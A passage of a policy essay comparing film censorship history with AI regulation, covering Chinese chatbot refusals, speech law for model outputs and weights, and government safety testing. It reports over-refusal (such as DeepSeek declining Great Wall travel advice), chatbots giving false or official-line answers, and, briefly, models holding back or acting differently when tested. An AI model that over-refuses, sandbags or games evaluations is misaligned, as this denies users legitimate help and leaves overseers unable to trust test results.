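The decision did not make the rule much clearer. In 2006 the FCC found a public television documentary about blues musicians indecent because of similar language. Congress raised the maximum fine that year from $32,500 to $325,000 per violation, so broadcasters had more to lose if they misjudged the rule.

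The Supreme Court decided the older cases in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), nine or ten years after the broadcasts. Fox had aired brief expletives during awards shows in 2002 and 2003, and ABC had shown about seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. The Court set aside the FCC's findings against both networks because the agency had not given them fair notice that such brief material could be indecent. The Court did not decide whether the FCC's policy violated the First Amendment.

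A film distributor with a New York license knew that the state would allow its film, whereas the ABC stations could not find out beforehand whether they would be punished. If its rules are vague and its penalties high, a regulator that only punishes can therefore cause more self-censorship than one that gives permission first. AI companies in China face the risks of both systems, because the regulator approves their services before release and supervises them afterward.

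### How Chinese models answer political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tested whether Chinese models avoid political subjects more than other models do. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They took the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and pages of Chinese Wikipedia that the government had blocked. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

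The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, for instance by not mentioning that Gao Yu is a journalist the authorities arrested.

| Model | Year tested | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | About 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | About 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
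| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | About 8% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

The gap in refusals is very large. The gap in accuracy is less consistent, since two of the Chinese models did about as well as the GPT models. Pan and Xu's automatic accuracy ratings also matched human judges' ratings only 83 percent of the time.

Some of the inaccurate answers were worse than a refusal, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

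Regulation could explain these results, but so could the training data. China has censored its internet for decades, so training data from Chinese websites will contain less about protests and dissidents. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to separate the two explanations.

First, they asked the same questions in English. If Chinese-language training text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused much less often in English. They did refuse less often, but the difference between the two languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

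They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions on subjects people in China can discuss openly. The Chinese models refused these far less often, which suggests they were not simply bad at answering questions about politics. But the comparison does less to rule out training data as the cause of the refusals, because censorship would have removed mainly the sensitive material.

Finally, they compared models released before and after China's rules took effect in August 2023. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before that date, refused least. But it also came from a university, and one early model is too few to show that the rules caused the difference.

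Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation is still a likely cause, particularly because a model that merely lacked information would probably guess wrongly or admit ignorance rather than decline so often. The models they tested are now old and predate the current national standard.

Even if regulation is the cause, most of these refusals may not be over-refusal. Chinese officials probably want a chatbot to decline a question about Liu Xiaobo, so a model that declines it is complying. To measure over-refusal, a researcher would need questions that officials would let a chatbot answer but a nervous developer might not. Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive questions come closest, and on those the Chinese models behaved more like the American ones.

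They also describe one apparent case of over-refusal. DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall. They suspect the cause was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

Unlike film studios, which had to choose to avoid a subject, AI developers can avoid one by accident. Training a model to refuse some questions can make it refuse similar ones, and a keyword filter blocks questions about tourism as well as politics if they contain the same keyword. DeepSeek's model could therefore have refused to discuss the Great Wall without anyone at the company deciding that the subject was too risky.

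### Questions about Xi Jinping

China's 5 percent limit on refusing questions that a model ought to answer gives some reason to expect Chinese chatbots to self-censor less than cautious film studios. But the limit applies to a test, and a company can be more cautious afterward. In July 2024 a developer at a Shanghai internet company told the *Financial Times* that models had to respond during official testing but that nobody was watching once they went live. The developer said some had a blanket ban on questions about President Xi Jinping to avoid trouble. The newspaper reported that Kimi, a popular chatbot, rejected most questions about him.

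Later tests show how such a block can work, though not that every chatbot has one. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that when DeepSeek was asked to compare the leadership styles of Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, an answer appeared and then vanished. Qwen similarly hid its own accurate description of Xi in the tests by Ablove and colleagues. A filter that reacts to Xi's name means the company doesn't have to judge each answer, but it blocks praise and plain facts along with criticism.

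The 5 percent limit might not catch a ban like this even during the test. In the minimum sample of 300 questions, a model may refuse up to 15. If ten questions concern Xi, it can refuse all ten and still pass, as long as it refuses no more than five others. A separate limit for each subject would prevent this.

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, and got official phrases as well as refusals. DeepSeek refused most often, while the other two gave longer answers, some of them misleading. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, "baseless speculation". When asked to compare China's political system with Western democracy, all three praised it in the Communist Party's own terms. These answers fit Penney's theory that people under pressure often conform rather than fall silent. The limit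 on refusals does nothing to discourage such answers.

The limit probably does reduce refusals. Its weakness is that an unnecessary refusal uses up only a small part of a company's 5 percent allowance, while an offensive answer about the country's leader could threaten the whole service.

### Missouri's complaint about a ranking

In the United States, officials can pressure a company over a chatbot's political answer even without a certification test. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* reports that Bailey called the answer "objectively" wrong and cited Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, among other things. He treated the ranking as possibly misleading to consumers.

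FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the threat put considerable pressure on OpenAI to change ChatGPT's answers. That is plausible, but FIRE offers no evidence that OpenAI changed anything, and Missouri did not sue. The case shows that an official tried to influence a model's political answers, but not that he succeeded.

Schauer's reasoning suggests that a cautious company would have its model decline to rank any president on antisemitism. OpenAI earns practically nothing from such rankings, whereas answering an investigation takes lawyers and time. Changing the ranking might only bring a complaint from an attorney general of the other party. Refusing would be safer, but users would lose the answer whether or not it was good.

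A company may face scrutiny even when its chatbot refuses to answer. Bailey sent similar letters to Google, Meta and Microsoft, although Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

American companies also have reasons not to refuse too much. Their customers can switch to a competitor, and OpenAI's test of political bias can count an unjustified refusal as a fault. The First Amendment may also give them a defense in court. But the ABC stations had constitutional rights too, and about 65 of them still chose not to air a film because of the risk.

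### A prediction about silence and evasion

Film and broadcast review suggests that when a state certifies a model's viewpoints, developers will make the model more cautious than the state requires. The effect should be strongest on subjects where the rules are vague and a mistake would have serious consequences, such as national leaders and breaking news. It should continue after the model passes its test, because officials can still punish the developer for an answer. If the test limits refusals, developers will replace some of them with bland or official phrases.

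China fits this prediction fairly well, although the best evidence of caution beyond what officials require is a few examples and one developer's account. The evidence from the United States is much weaker. Missouri's letter gave developers a reason to be cautious, but nobody has shown that it changed a model.

Researchers could test the prediction by asking certified Chinese services, through ordinary accounts, about topics that state media already discuss openly, including leaders. If the services answered as often and as informatively as foreign models, the prediction would be wrong. It would also be less plausible if a regulator published clear examples of acceptable answers on a subject and developers remained just as evasive about it, because vague rules could not then explain their caution.

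## How review regimes are limited, loosened or abolished

Studios and developers have to be this cautious only while someone can refuse them approval or punish them. American film reviewers lost most of that power in the courts and in the market. Some governments have also relaxed review on their own because it was too much work or too unpopular.

### Fifty years of American court cases

In 1915 the film company Mutual argued that Ohio's board violated the state constitution's guarantee of free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that showing films was "a business pure and simple", run for profit like other spectacles, and not part of the press. It also thought films were unusually capable of evil because they were attractive and drew men, women and children together. Ohio could therefore license films much as cities licensed theaters.

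The Supreme Court expanded First Amendment protection before it reversed that decision. In 1925 it began applying the First Amendment to the states. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), it voted five to four to strike down a law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers. It added that a government might still stop some publications in advance, such as obscene material or the sailing dates of troopships. Films gained First Amendment protection only with *Burstyn* in 1952, 37 years after Mutual lost.

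*Burstyn* and the cases that followed struck down particular words in the film laws, so legislatures could try new ones. The distributor Times Film wanted to abolish the review boards. It refused to submit *Don Juan*, a film of Mozart's opera *Don Giovanni*, and argued that Chicago had no right to require that any film be submitted before it was shown.

The company lost by one vote at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Times Film Corp. v. City of Chicago* (1961). Justice Clark, who had written *Burstyn*, said that the company was claiming a right to show any film at least once, even one that incited a riot, and that the Constitution gave nobody such a right. He did not decide whether Chicago's standards or procedures were valid, because the company had not challenged them. Chief Justice Earl Warren, dissenting, warned that the same reasoning could lead to censors for newspapers, books and television.

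### The three safeguards in *Freedman*

Times Film and its lawyer, Felix Bilgrey, then tried a narrower argument in Maryland. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the company worked with Ronald Freedman, the Baltimore exhibitor who showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without a license. They had chosen a French film about the Irish revolution that censors were unlikely to object to, so that the case would be only about the procedure. In 1965 all nine justices voted to reverse Freedman's conviction. Justice William Brennan, one of the four dissenters in 1961, wrote the opinion.

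The U.S. Supreme Court did not forbid states to review films. It allowed them to continue on three conditions.

Brennan's first condition put the burden on the censor. Under Maryland's law, a distributor whose film the board had refused had to sue and persuade a judge that the film was lawful. Now the board had to license the film or go to court itself and prove that the Constitution did not protect the film, which usually meant proving that it was obscene.

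The second condition was a short, fixed time limit. Maryland's law gave the board no deadline. Brennan required the board to decide within a "specified brief period", and any ban before the final judgment had to be as short as a court could manage. He did not set a number of days, but later cases suggest what counted as brief. In 1968 the Court rejected a Chicago procedure that took 50 to 57 days before a case reached a judge. In 1971 it gave customs officers 14 days to start a case over obscene imports and the courts 60 days to finish it.

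The third was a prompt final decision by a judge. Brennan's example was a New York procedure for obscene books, which guaranteed a trial within a day after the parties filed their arguments and a ruling within two days after the trial ended. He also suggested that distributors could submit films early enough for any case to finish before the advertised opening.

These conditions matter most when an applicant has little reason to challenge a ban. An exhibitor might not earn enough from one film to pay for a long lawsuit, and a distributor could skip Maryland, since only four states and a handful of cities still had active censors. An unlawful ban could therefore remain in force. *Freedman* made the state bear the cost of starting a case.

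Justices Black and Douglas would have gone further and abolished film censorship, "no matter how speedy or prolonged it may be".

### How the state boards closed

Two weeks after *Freedman*, the Court applied it to New York's ban on the Danish film *A Stranger Knocks*, and New York's licensing ended that year. Kansas and Virginia gave up theirs in 1966.

Virginia's figures help explain why a state might decide not to rebuild its review system. According to the Zinn Education Project, a history-teaching organization, the state reviewed more than 52,000 films from 1922 to 1966. It required changes to more than 2,000, or about one in 25, and rejected 157, of which 38 later won approval. Under the new rules, Virginia would have had to take each disputed film to court and prove it obscene. It could already do that under its criminal law without reviewing every film before release.

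Maryland rewrote its law to include the three safeguards, and its board went on licensing films for another sixteen years. *Freedman* left film boards legal but made them slower to act and more expensive to run.

The legislature eventually closed the Maryland board. Under a "sunset law" passed three years earlier, useless state agencies would expire unless lawmakers voted to keep them. According to a June 1981 *New York Times* report reposted by the Delmar Historical and Art Society (2018), Mary Avara, the board's best-known member, defended it before a legislative committee by saying she had "looked at more naked bodies than 50,000 doctors". The effort to save the board failed in the state senate by 25 votes to 20.

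The board might have survived longer if the law had instead required a vote to abolish it, since only a few votes separated the two sides. The American memo on neutral AI models also expires unless someone renews it, but the budget office's director can extend it much more easily than a legislature can revive an agency.

### South Korea's court goes further

South Korea's constitution expressly bans licensing and censorship of speech and the press, which makes it stricter than the First Amendment on this point. Filmmakers could make little use of the ban until the country became a democracy in 1987 and opened a Constitutional Court the following year. Several independent filmmakers had shown their work without approval, including *Oh! Dreamland*, a film about the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980.

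In October 1996 the court struck down prior review of films. It identified forbidden censorship by four features:

- a duty to submit a work before release
- review by an administrative body
- a ban on releasing anything the body has not approved
- some means of enforcing the procedure

The government argued that a civilian committee did the reviewing. The court treated the committee as part of the state because of who had set it up and who controlled its membership.

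A rating board took over, and within a few years it had some of its predecessor's power. No film could open without a rating, and the board could postpone a rating for up to three months at a time. In 2001 the court struck down the power to postpone as well, because the board could use it repeatedly to keep a film out of cinemas indefinitely.

In 2008 South Korea's Constitutional Court ended the compulsory review of broadcast advertisements. A private association had been checking them, but the broadcasting regulator had given the association the job and still had influence over it. Broadcasters later arranged their own review.

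The advertising case is the most useful one for AI. If the South Korean government left an industry body to certify models under its supervision, it would still face a constitutional challenge, provided the court treated a model's answers as speech. The earlier cases suggest that one ruling may not end the government's veto, because officials can rebuild it inside a system meant only to classify.

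### *The Moon Is Blue* and the end of the Code

Hollywood's Production Code had no legal force, so its opponents could defeat it without a court ruling if cinemas would show films that lacked the Code office's seal.

In Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* (1953), two men try to seduce a young woman who talks frankly about her virginity and remains a virgin. The Code office refused the film a seal because it treated seduction as a joke. The Legion of Decency condemned it, and Kansas, Maryland and Ohio banned it. United Artists left the studios' trade association, released the film anyway, and took in roughly $3.5 million from American cinemas.

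A few years earlier, most of the best cinemas would probably have turned the film down. But the *Paramount* decision of 1948 was now forcing the big studios to sell their cinemas, and the new owners had no stake in the Code. Television had also helped cut cinema attendance to about half its 1946 level, so cinemas wanted films that people could not see at home.

The association responded by gradually loosening the Code. In 1955 Preminger released *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, again without a seal, and the next year the association dropped its flat ban on drug addiction as a subject. In 1961 it gave both of his films the seals it had refused them. In 1966 it made an exception for the language in *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, and MGM used a subsidiary to release *Blow-Up*, which contained nudity, without a seal.

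By then the seal mattered little, but the studios still worried about local governments. The Supreme Court's April 1968 rulings on the Dallas and New York age limits suggested that a city could classify films itself if it drafted its ordinance better. Jack Valenti, the association's head, later cited these rulings as one reason for introducing age ratings that November. Under the ratings, producers could include almost anything if they accepted a smaller audience.

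The market thus changed the standard and the penalty, but the same trade association went on reviewing films. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could face similar pressure if its approval had no legal force. A developer that released a popular model without approval and kept its customers would make it easier for others to do the same. If large companies or their insurers insisted on approval, as the studios' cinemas once did, the authority could resist this pressure for much longer.

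### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said publicly that the answer broke Indian law.

On March 1 India's technology ministry sent an advisory to online platforms. The ministry said that anyone wanting to offer an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model to Indian users had to get the government's explicit permission before doing so and label the model as fallible. Platforms had fifteen days to report what they had done.

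The ministry had no office to examine models, no test for them and no published procedure for granting permission. Lawyers doubted that any existing law allowed it to demand permission. Indian founders and American investors attacked the plan, and within days Chandrasekhar said it was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labels but dropped the permission requirement.

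India has required permits for films for more than seventy years, so its government is not opposed to prior review in principle. But film certification has a statute, a board, fees and an industry used to all three, and the AI advisory had none of these. The ministry could not have done the job of reviewing models. It gave up that job after the affected companies complained, before any review had started and so before a backlog could form.

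### How China has eased its filing system

China's regulator loosened a system that was already working. Its first draft of the chatbot rules, in April 2023, required output to be true and accurate and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final measures that July called for effective steps toward accuracy and dropped the deadline. As the number of applicants grew, officials let more of them use a lighter registration process.

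In September and October 2026, 63 percent of new approvals came through registration, compared with 51 percent over the first ten months of the year. The Cyberspace Administration of China can therefore admit many more services without running proportionally more full tests.

This easing applies to services whose underlying model officials had already checked. Companies with their own models still face the full political test, and companion chatbots, which worried officials, face extra assessments. Officials can also reverse any of this without a court's approval, as Chinese game companies found when the regulator twice stopped issuing licenses.

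### Are a model's answers protected speech?

*Freedman* protects applicants only if the law they are challenging restricts speech. American lawyers disagree about whether a law on AI models does.

In one early case, a mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with its chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused the company's request to dismiss the lawsuit on First Amendment grounds. She wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed that view.

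In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the ruling is wrong and that readers have a right to information whatever its source. His examples include *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the post office withheld a Chinese magazine until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement because it burdened the American reader's rights. Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control, as newspapers do, when they choose training data and decide how a model should behave.

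Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that no protected speaker communicates anything when a chatbot answers a question. He reasons that the model has no constitutional rights, its developer has usually never thought about the question, and the user asked because they did not know the answer. He compares developers to parents, whose children's remarks are not their own. Salib accepts that people have some right to hear what a model produces, but thinks a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest is enough to justify a restriction.

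That wording echoes *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics lost their bid to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government would not let into the country. Like the magazine's reader in *Lamont*, they wanted ideas from a foreigner with no First Amendment rights of his own, so much depends on which case a judge finds closer to one about a chatbot. *Lamont* seems the better fit for a domestic law about a chatbot's answers, because *Mandel* rested on the government's broad power over immigration.

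Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, take a stricter view than Salib. They argue that because a model has no intention to communicate, its output is not speech and users have at most a weak right to receive it. But they concede that some protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs a model toward a particular output.

That concession matters for values tests because developers have often thought hard about how a model should discuss abortion or a disputed election, and trained it accordingly, even if they may never have considered most of what it says about gardening or tax law. A government that certified a model's viewpoints would therefore be regulating the part of the model that is most plausibly someone's expression. Some developers also write long documents describing the values they want a model to have, and people undoubtedly wrote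 at least some of these documents. Nicolas McMullan and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of such documents raises First Amendment problems.

Even Salib expects rules against racist or bigoted output to face the biggest challenges and rules against deadly output to face the fewest. The two sides are therefore closer on political tests than their theories suggest, but they disagree much more about safety rules.

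### Are a model's weights protected speech?

A law might also restrict the release of a model's weights, its trained parameters. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine, unlike source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a related argument about a bill that would restrict a model only if its developer could not certify it as reasonably safe. Such a law would regulate the function of weights rather than any ideas they express.

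The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the American government required a license to export encryption software, and two academics sued. In *Bernstein* (1999), an appeals court called the rule an unlawful prior restraint on source code. The ruling lost its force when the court agreed to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. In *Junger* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but applied a test that was easier for the government to meet because the rules were aimed at what the code did. A model's weights are far harder for a person to read than source code, so they probably have a weaker claim to that protection.

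Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that a licensing system for dangerous models would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, even if courts gave models some protection. They see administrative law as a bigger obstacle, because an agency would need a new act of Congress to run such a system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic and finds only a narrow path for federal rules on open-weight models.

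In 1979 the US government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. According to Justia, the injunction ended when the same information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court reviewed it. A court order against an open-weight model would also be useless once copies had spread.

### What *Freedman* would require of an AI license

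Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system that licenses them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This looks sensible. If courts later decide that weights are speech, a system without these safeguards could collapse after companies and officials have spent years relying on it. If courts decide that they are not, the government will have lost little by working to a deadline and defending its refusals.

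The American reviews of 2026 would need a lot of changes.

| Safeguard | Maryland's film law before 1965 | US review of new models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The censor must go to court and prove its case | The exhibitor had to sue | The government need not go to court |
| Short, fixed time | No deadline for the board | Up to 30 days' early access, a limit that developers cannot enforce |
| Prompt decision by a judge | Six months in the one case with a known duration | No provision for a judge's decision |

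The administration may not be able to avoid *Freedman* by arguing that its program is voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors letters that listed titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission couldn't ban books, but the Supreme Court treated the letters as censorship because distributors reasonably took them as threats. A developer might compare those letters to a White House request made two weeks after export controls had shut down a competitor's models.

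A second answer would be that officials are measuring a model's hacking ability, not its opinions. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Court relaxed the *Freedman* deadlines for a city that licensed adult businesses under "neutral and nondiscretionary criteria" without trying to censor their content. A published hacking benchmark with a fixed threshold could fit that description. The current federal framework, which Conner described in October as still unpublished, is harder to defend this way.

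If courts treat a model's answers as speech at all, a compulsory license that depended on the political viewpoints in those answers would probably be struck down, whatever procedure the government followed. A film board that went to court quickly could still win by proving that a film was obscene, but there is no similar category of unprotected political opinion, and the *Lady Chatterley* ruling protects the advocacy of unpopular ideas.

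The purchasing rules are legally safer for the government because anyone may still publish a model that an agency declines to buy, and a buyer has to be able to choose. The rules would become vulnerable to challenge if officials used a contract to control the model's output for the developer's other customers.

A company would also have to be willing to sue. Freedman risked a conviction over one film that he did not need. A large AI developer has contracts, export licenses and future releases that officials could delay, so it may prefer to negotiate. A group of users or a small open-source developer might be more likely to sue, as writers and producers did in the Family Viewing Hour case.

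### Which governments are likely to loosen review, and how

Courts can remove a values test only where judges are independent and the constitution gives them grounds to do so. The United States and South Korea meet both conditions. India has independent courts, but its Supreme Court upheld film censorship in the *Abbas* case. Indian companies would therefore probably do better to lobby ministers, as they did in March 2024, than to go to court. In China, officials decide, and they respond to backlogs and to the needs of an industry they want to succeed.

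The market can weaken a private certificate almost anywhere, but it has much less effect on a legal permit. A Chinese company that offered a chatbot without filing would risk having it removed from the app stores, however popular it was.

The film record suggests that if the United States required AI models to pass a test of their viewpoints, the requirement would lose in court. A license based on dangerous capabilities could last if Congress wrote deadlines and appeals into it. China will probably keep moving more services to the lighter procedure while keeping the political test for the underlying models. A review system with its own staff, fees and list of approved products is likely to outlast its usefulness, as Maryland's board did, but one that exists only in an official letter can disappear in two weeks.

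An American appeals court ruling that upheld a compulsory test of political answers would count strongly against this prediction. So would a Chinese decision to drop core socialist values from the filing tests while keeping the rest. The timing is much less certain. Film companies waited half a century for *Freedman*, and one such case can take as long as AI developers have taken to release several generations of models.

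## What carries over to government safety tests

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI, each of which would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model. Their sponsors worry about cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, risks that no film board had to consider. How far film review can guide government safety tests depends on how closely a model resembles a film.

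### How models differ from films

An examiner can watch all of a film but can only sample what a model produces. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. An examiner who tests 1,000 conversations has a 99 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answers, and would need to test about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the public has 10 million conversations with the model each day, the model will give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

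Two of the predictions from film review are more likely to hold for AI because safety tests sample a model's behavior. Officials have more reason to turn broad terms into percentages, and developers have more room to do well on the test without improving the model. But film history is a poor guide to how far an approval can be trusted, because New York's examiners had seen every scene they licensed, whereas a certificate for a model is an estimate based on a sample.

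Unlike a finished film, an AI model keeps changing as its developers update it, so a certificate can be out of date within weeks. Officials will therefore want to keep supervising a model after they approve it. American broadcasting is a better precedent for this supervision than film, because the FCC could punish a station at any time. If AI developers react to that threat as the ABC stations did when they declined to air *Saving Private Ryan*, they will stay cautious long after passing the test.

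Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals. Bangladeshi cinemas also altered films after approval, but they had to splice each print by hand, and the police could seize the reels. A government that certifies an open-weight model's viewpoints will have little control over the copies, so the predictions about viewpoint tests are weaker for these models. For dangerous capabilities, the decision before release matters more than it did for films, because nobody can recall the copies.

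Finally, some of the harm a model can cause has little to do with ideas. Film boards feared that films would corrupt their viewers but rarely had good evidence that one had, whereas an examiner can show that a model can break into a computer network by having it break into a test network. Vague standards should therefore cause less trouble in hacking tests than in tests of political balance. Self-censorship should also matter less, since making a model worse at hacking deprives the public of very little lawful expression. Delay matters more, because a model held back for six months may be obsolete, and hospitals and banks may be waiting to use it to fix their software.

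### Is drug or aircraft approval a better comparison?

Many people who favor testing AI before release compare it to product safety rather than censorship. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, says that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a doubtful example, because American carmakers certify their own new cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the safety regulator tests a selection later. Medicines and aircraft are better examples, since the government has to approve them before anyone can sell or fly them.

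Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, the manufacturer tests it on people, usually by randomly assigning patients to the drug or an alternative. The agency then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular disease. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft design, engineers must show, for example, that the wings can withstand one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service. They must also show that any failure that would destroy an airliner is expected to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

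Both are better guides than film for tests of capability. Whether a model can help someone make a virus more infectious is a factual question, like whether a drug damages the liver, and examiners with different politics should be able to agree on the answer. The comparison with drugs is limited, though, because the FDA approves a drug for stated uses, while people use the same model for recipes and for network security. A reassuring result is also weaker evidence for a model than for a drug. One successful break-in proves that a model can hack a network, but repeated failures might mean only that the testers gave it poor tools or that it held back.

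Aircraft approval is a more useful guide for tests of conduct, because aviation engineers study how a whole system behaves when something goes wrong. But they understand the parts of an aircraft well enough to calculate how one failure will affect the rest, and nobody can do that with a model's parameters. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior.

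Aviation has had some of the same problems as film review. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. During development, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software more powerful, and some FAA engineers reviewing the aircraft did not learn of the change. The software contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. An AI agency modeled on the FAA would therefore still have to worry about delegation and changes made during the review.

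Neither comparison helps with viewpoints. Researchers can count heart attacks in a drug trial, but no trial can establish how a chatbot should describe Taiwan's status, so somebody has to choose the acceptable answer, as film boards did.

Reviewers also have similar incentives whatever they review. An FDA official who approves a harmful drug may have to explain it to Congress, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know whom to blame. Sexton illustrates the FDA's slowness with a sunscreen ingredient it approved in 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. The Supreme Court made much the same point about film censors when it said that their business is to censor. Film history is therefore useful for deciding on deadlines, appeals and who should do the testing, though it is of little use in deciding what counts as a dangerous capability.

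### Compulsory vetting and the case against a license

Sexton thinks the current voluntary system is too weak and too arbitrary. A developer can leave it at any time, and CAISI, the government's testing center, has a budget of only $15 million. He notes that the order against Anthropic's Fable followed a report from another company rather than a systematic evaluation. That company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier tests.

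He also argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently, and asks whether the administration's poor relations with Anthropic were the reason. His evidence for the similarity is thin, because the article he cites compares the two models as coding agents, not as hacking tools. But the question is reasonable when a government publishes neither its standard nor its reasons.

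He proposes a compulsory, independent evaluation of whether a model is safe to release, and a ban on releasing any model that fails. He would put a time limit on decisions to block a model and give first access to people who defend critical infrastructure. Congress could assign the evaluations to CAISI, with at least $100 million a year, or to government-licensed private verifiers.

Opponents of licensing think it would give officials too much power over companies those officials dislike. Sexton concedes that a president could misuse the authority to block releases, but says the White House already has a veto in practice. That was true in the summer of 2026. A law could limit that veto by specifying the grounds for using it, but it could also make vetoes routine.

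A more practical objection is that nobody knows how to prove a model is safe. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favor of private verifiers, says that testers can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot tell when they have tested enough. This is a serious problem for licensing, which would require developers to prove safety before release. It is less serious if the government instead has the power to stop dangerous models, because a single successful attack in a test can prove a danger.

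That difference favors compulsory testing, with a limited power to delay a release, over requiring a permit for every model. A very capable open-weight model might be an exception. If its release would be irreversible and could cause enormous harm, it is reasonable to require strong evidence from the developer first.

### Publish the standard and set a deadline

A review law should state which models it covers and what would make one fail. New York's film distributors had to guess what "sacrilegious" meant, and the American framework for new models is still secret. Vague rules also let reviewers add their own grounds, as the Dallas film board may have done with *Viva Maria*.

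Published thresholds can go out of date. The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. It requires outside verification only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If a small company found a cheaper way to train a dangerous model, Congress might have to change the law to cover it.

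Even a published standard can leave a lot to the reviewer's judgment. Under the same text, verifiers would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA makes a similar judgment about drugs, but it has trial results for one disease. A verifier would have to weigh the benefits to millions of users against a small and uncertain chance of mass deaths, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

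Reviewers need a deadline because without one they can ban something by doing nothing, as Maryland's film board could before *Freedman*. The law also has to say what happens when officials miss the deadline. If the model stays off the market, delay amounts to a ban, as happened to Chinese games in 2018 and 2021. If the developer may go ahead, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this second problem about one plan for federal review, whose effectiveness would depend on whether CAISI could keep pace with every major release.

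A reasonable compromise is to allow release when the deadline passes, unless officials have given written reasons for a short delay. This would still pressure testers to finish quickly, and some dangers take months to find. A company could also submit several models at once and leave the agency too little time for any of them.

### Keep the questions secret and the testers independent

Developers should not see the test questions in advance, because a model trained on most of them can pass without improving. Keeping the questions secret is hard if examiners test the model through the developer's service, because every question then passes through the developer's computers. Officials could instead run a copy of the model on government machines, but thieves or foreign spies might then try to steal it.

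Secret questions also make it hard for the public to hold the examiners accountable. Outsiders cannot tell whether the questions are fair, or whether officials have added questions about immigration to a test of hacking. A developer whose model fails cannot argue that an answer key it has not seen is wrong, whereas New York's film distributors at least knew which film the examiners had watched.

School exam boards reduce this problem by publishing past papers. An AI agency could publish the subjects it tests, its scoring method and its retired questions, except those that would help someone build a weapon. A judge or a panel with security clearance could read the current questions. The agency would have to keep paying for new questions, and the public would still have to trust the judge or panel about the most sensitive tests.

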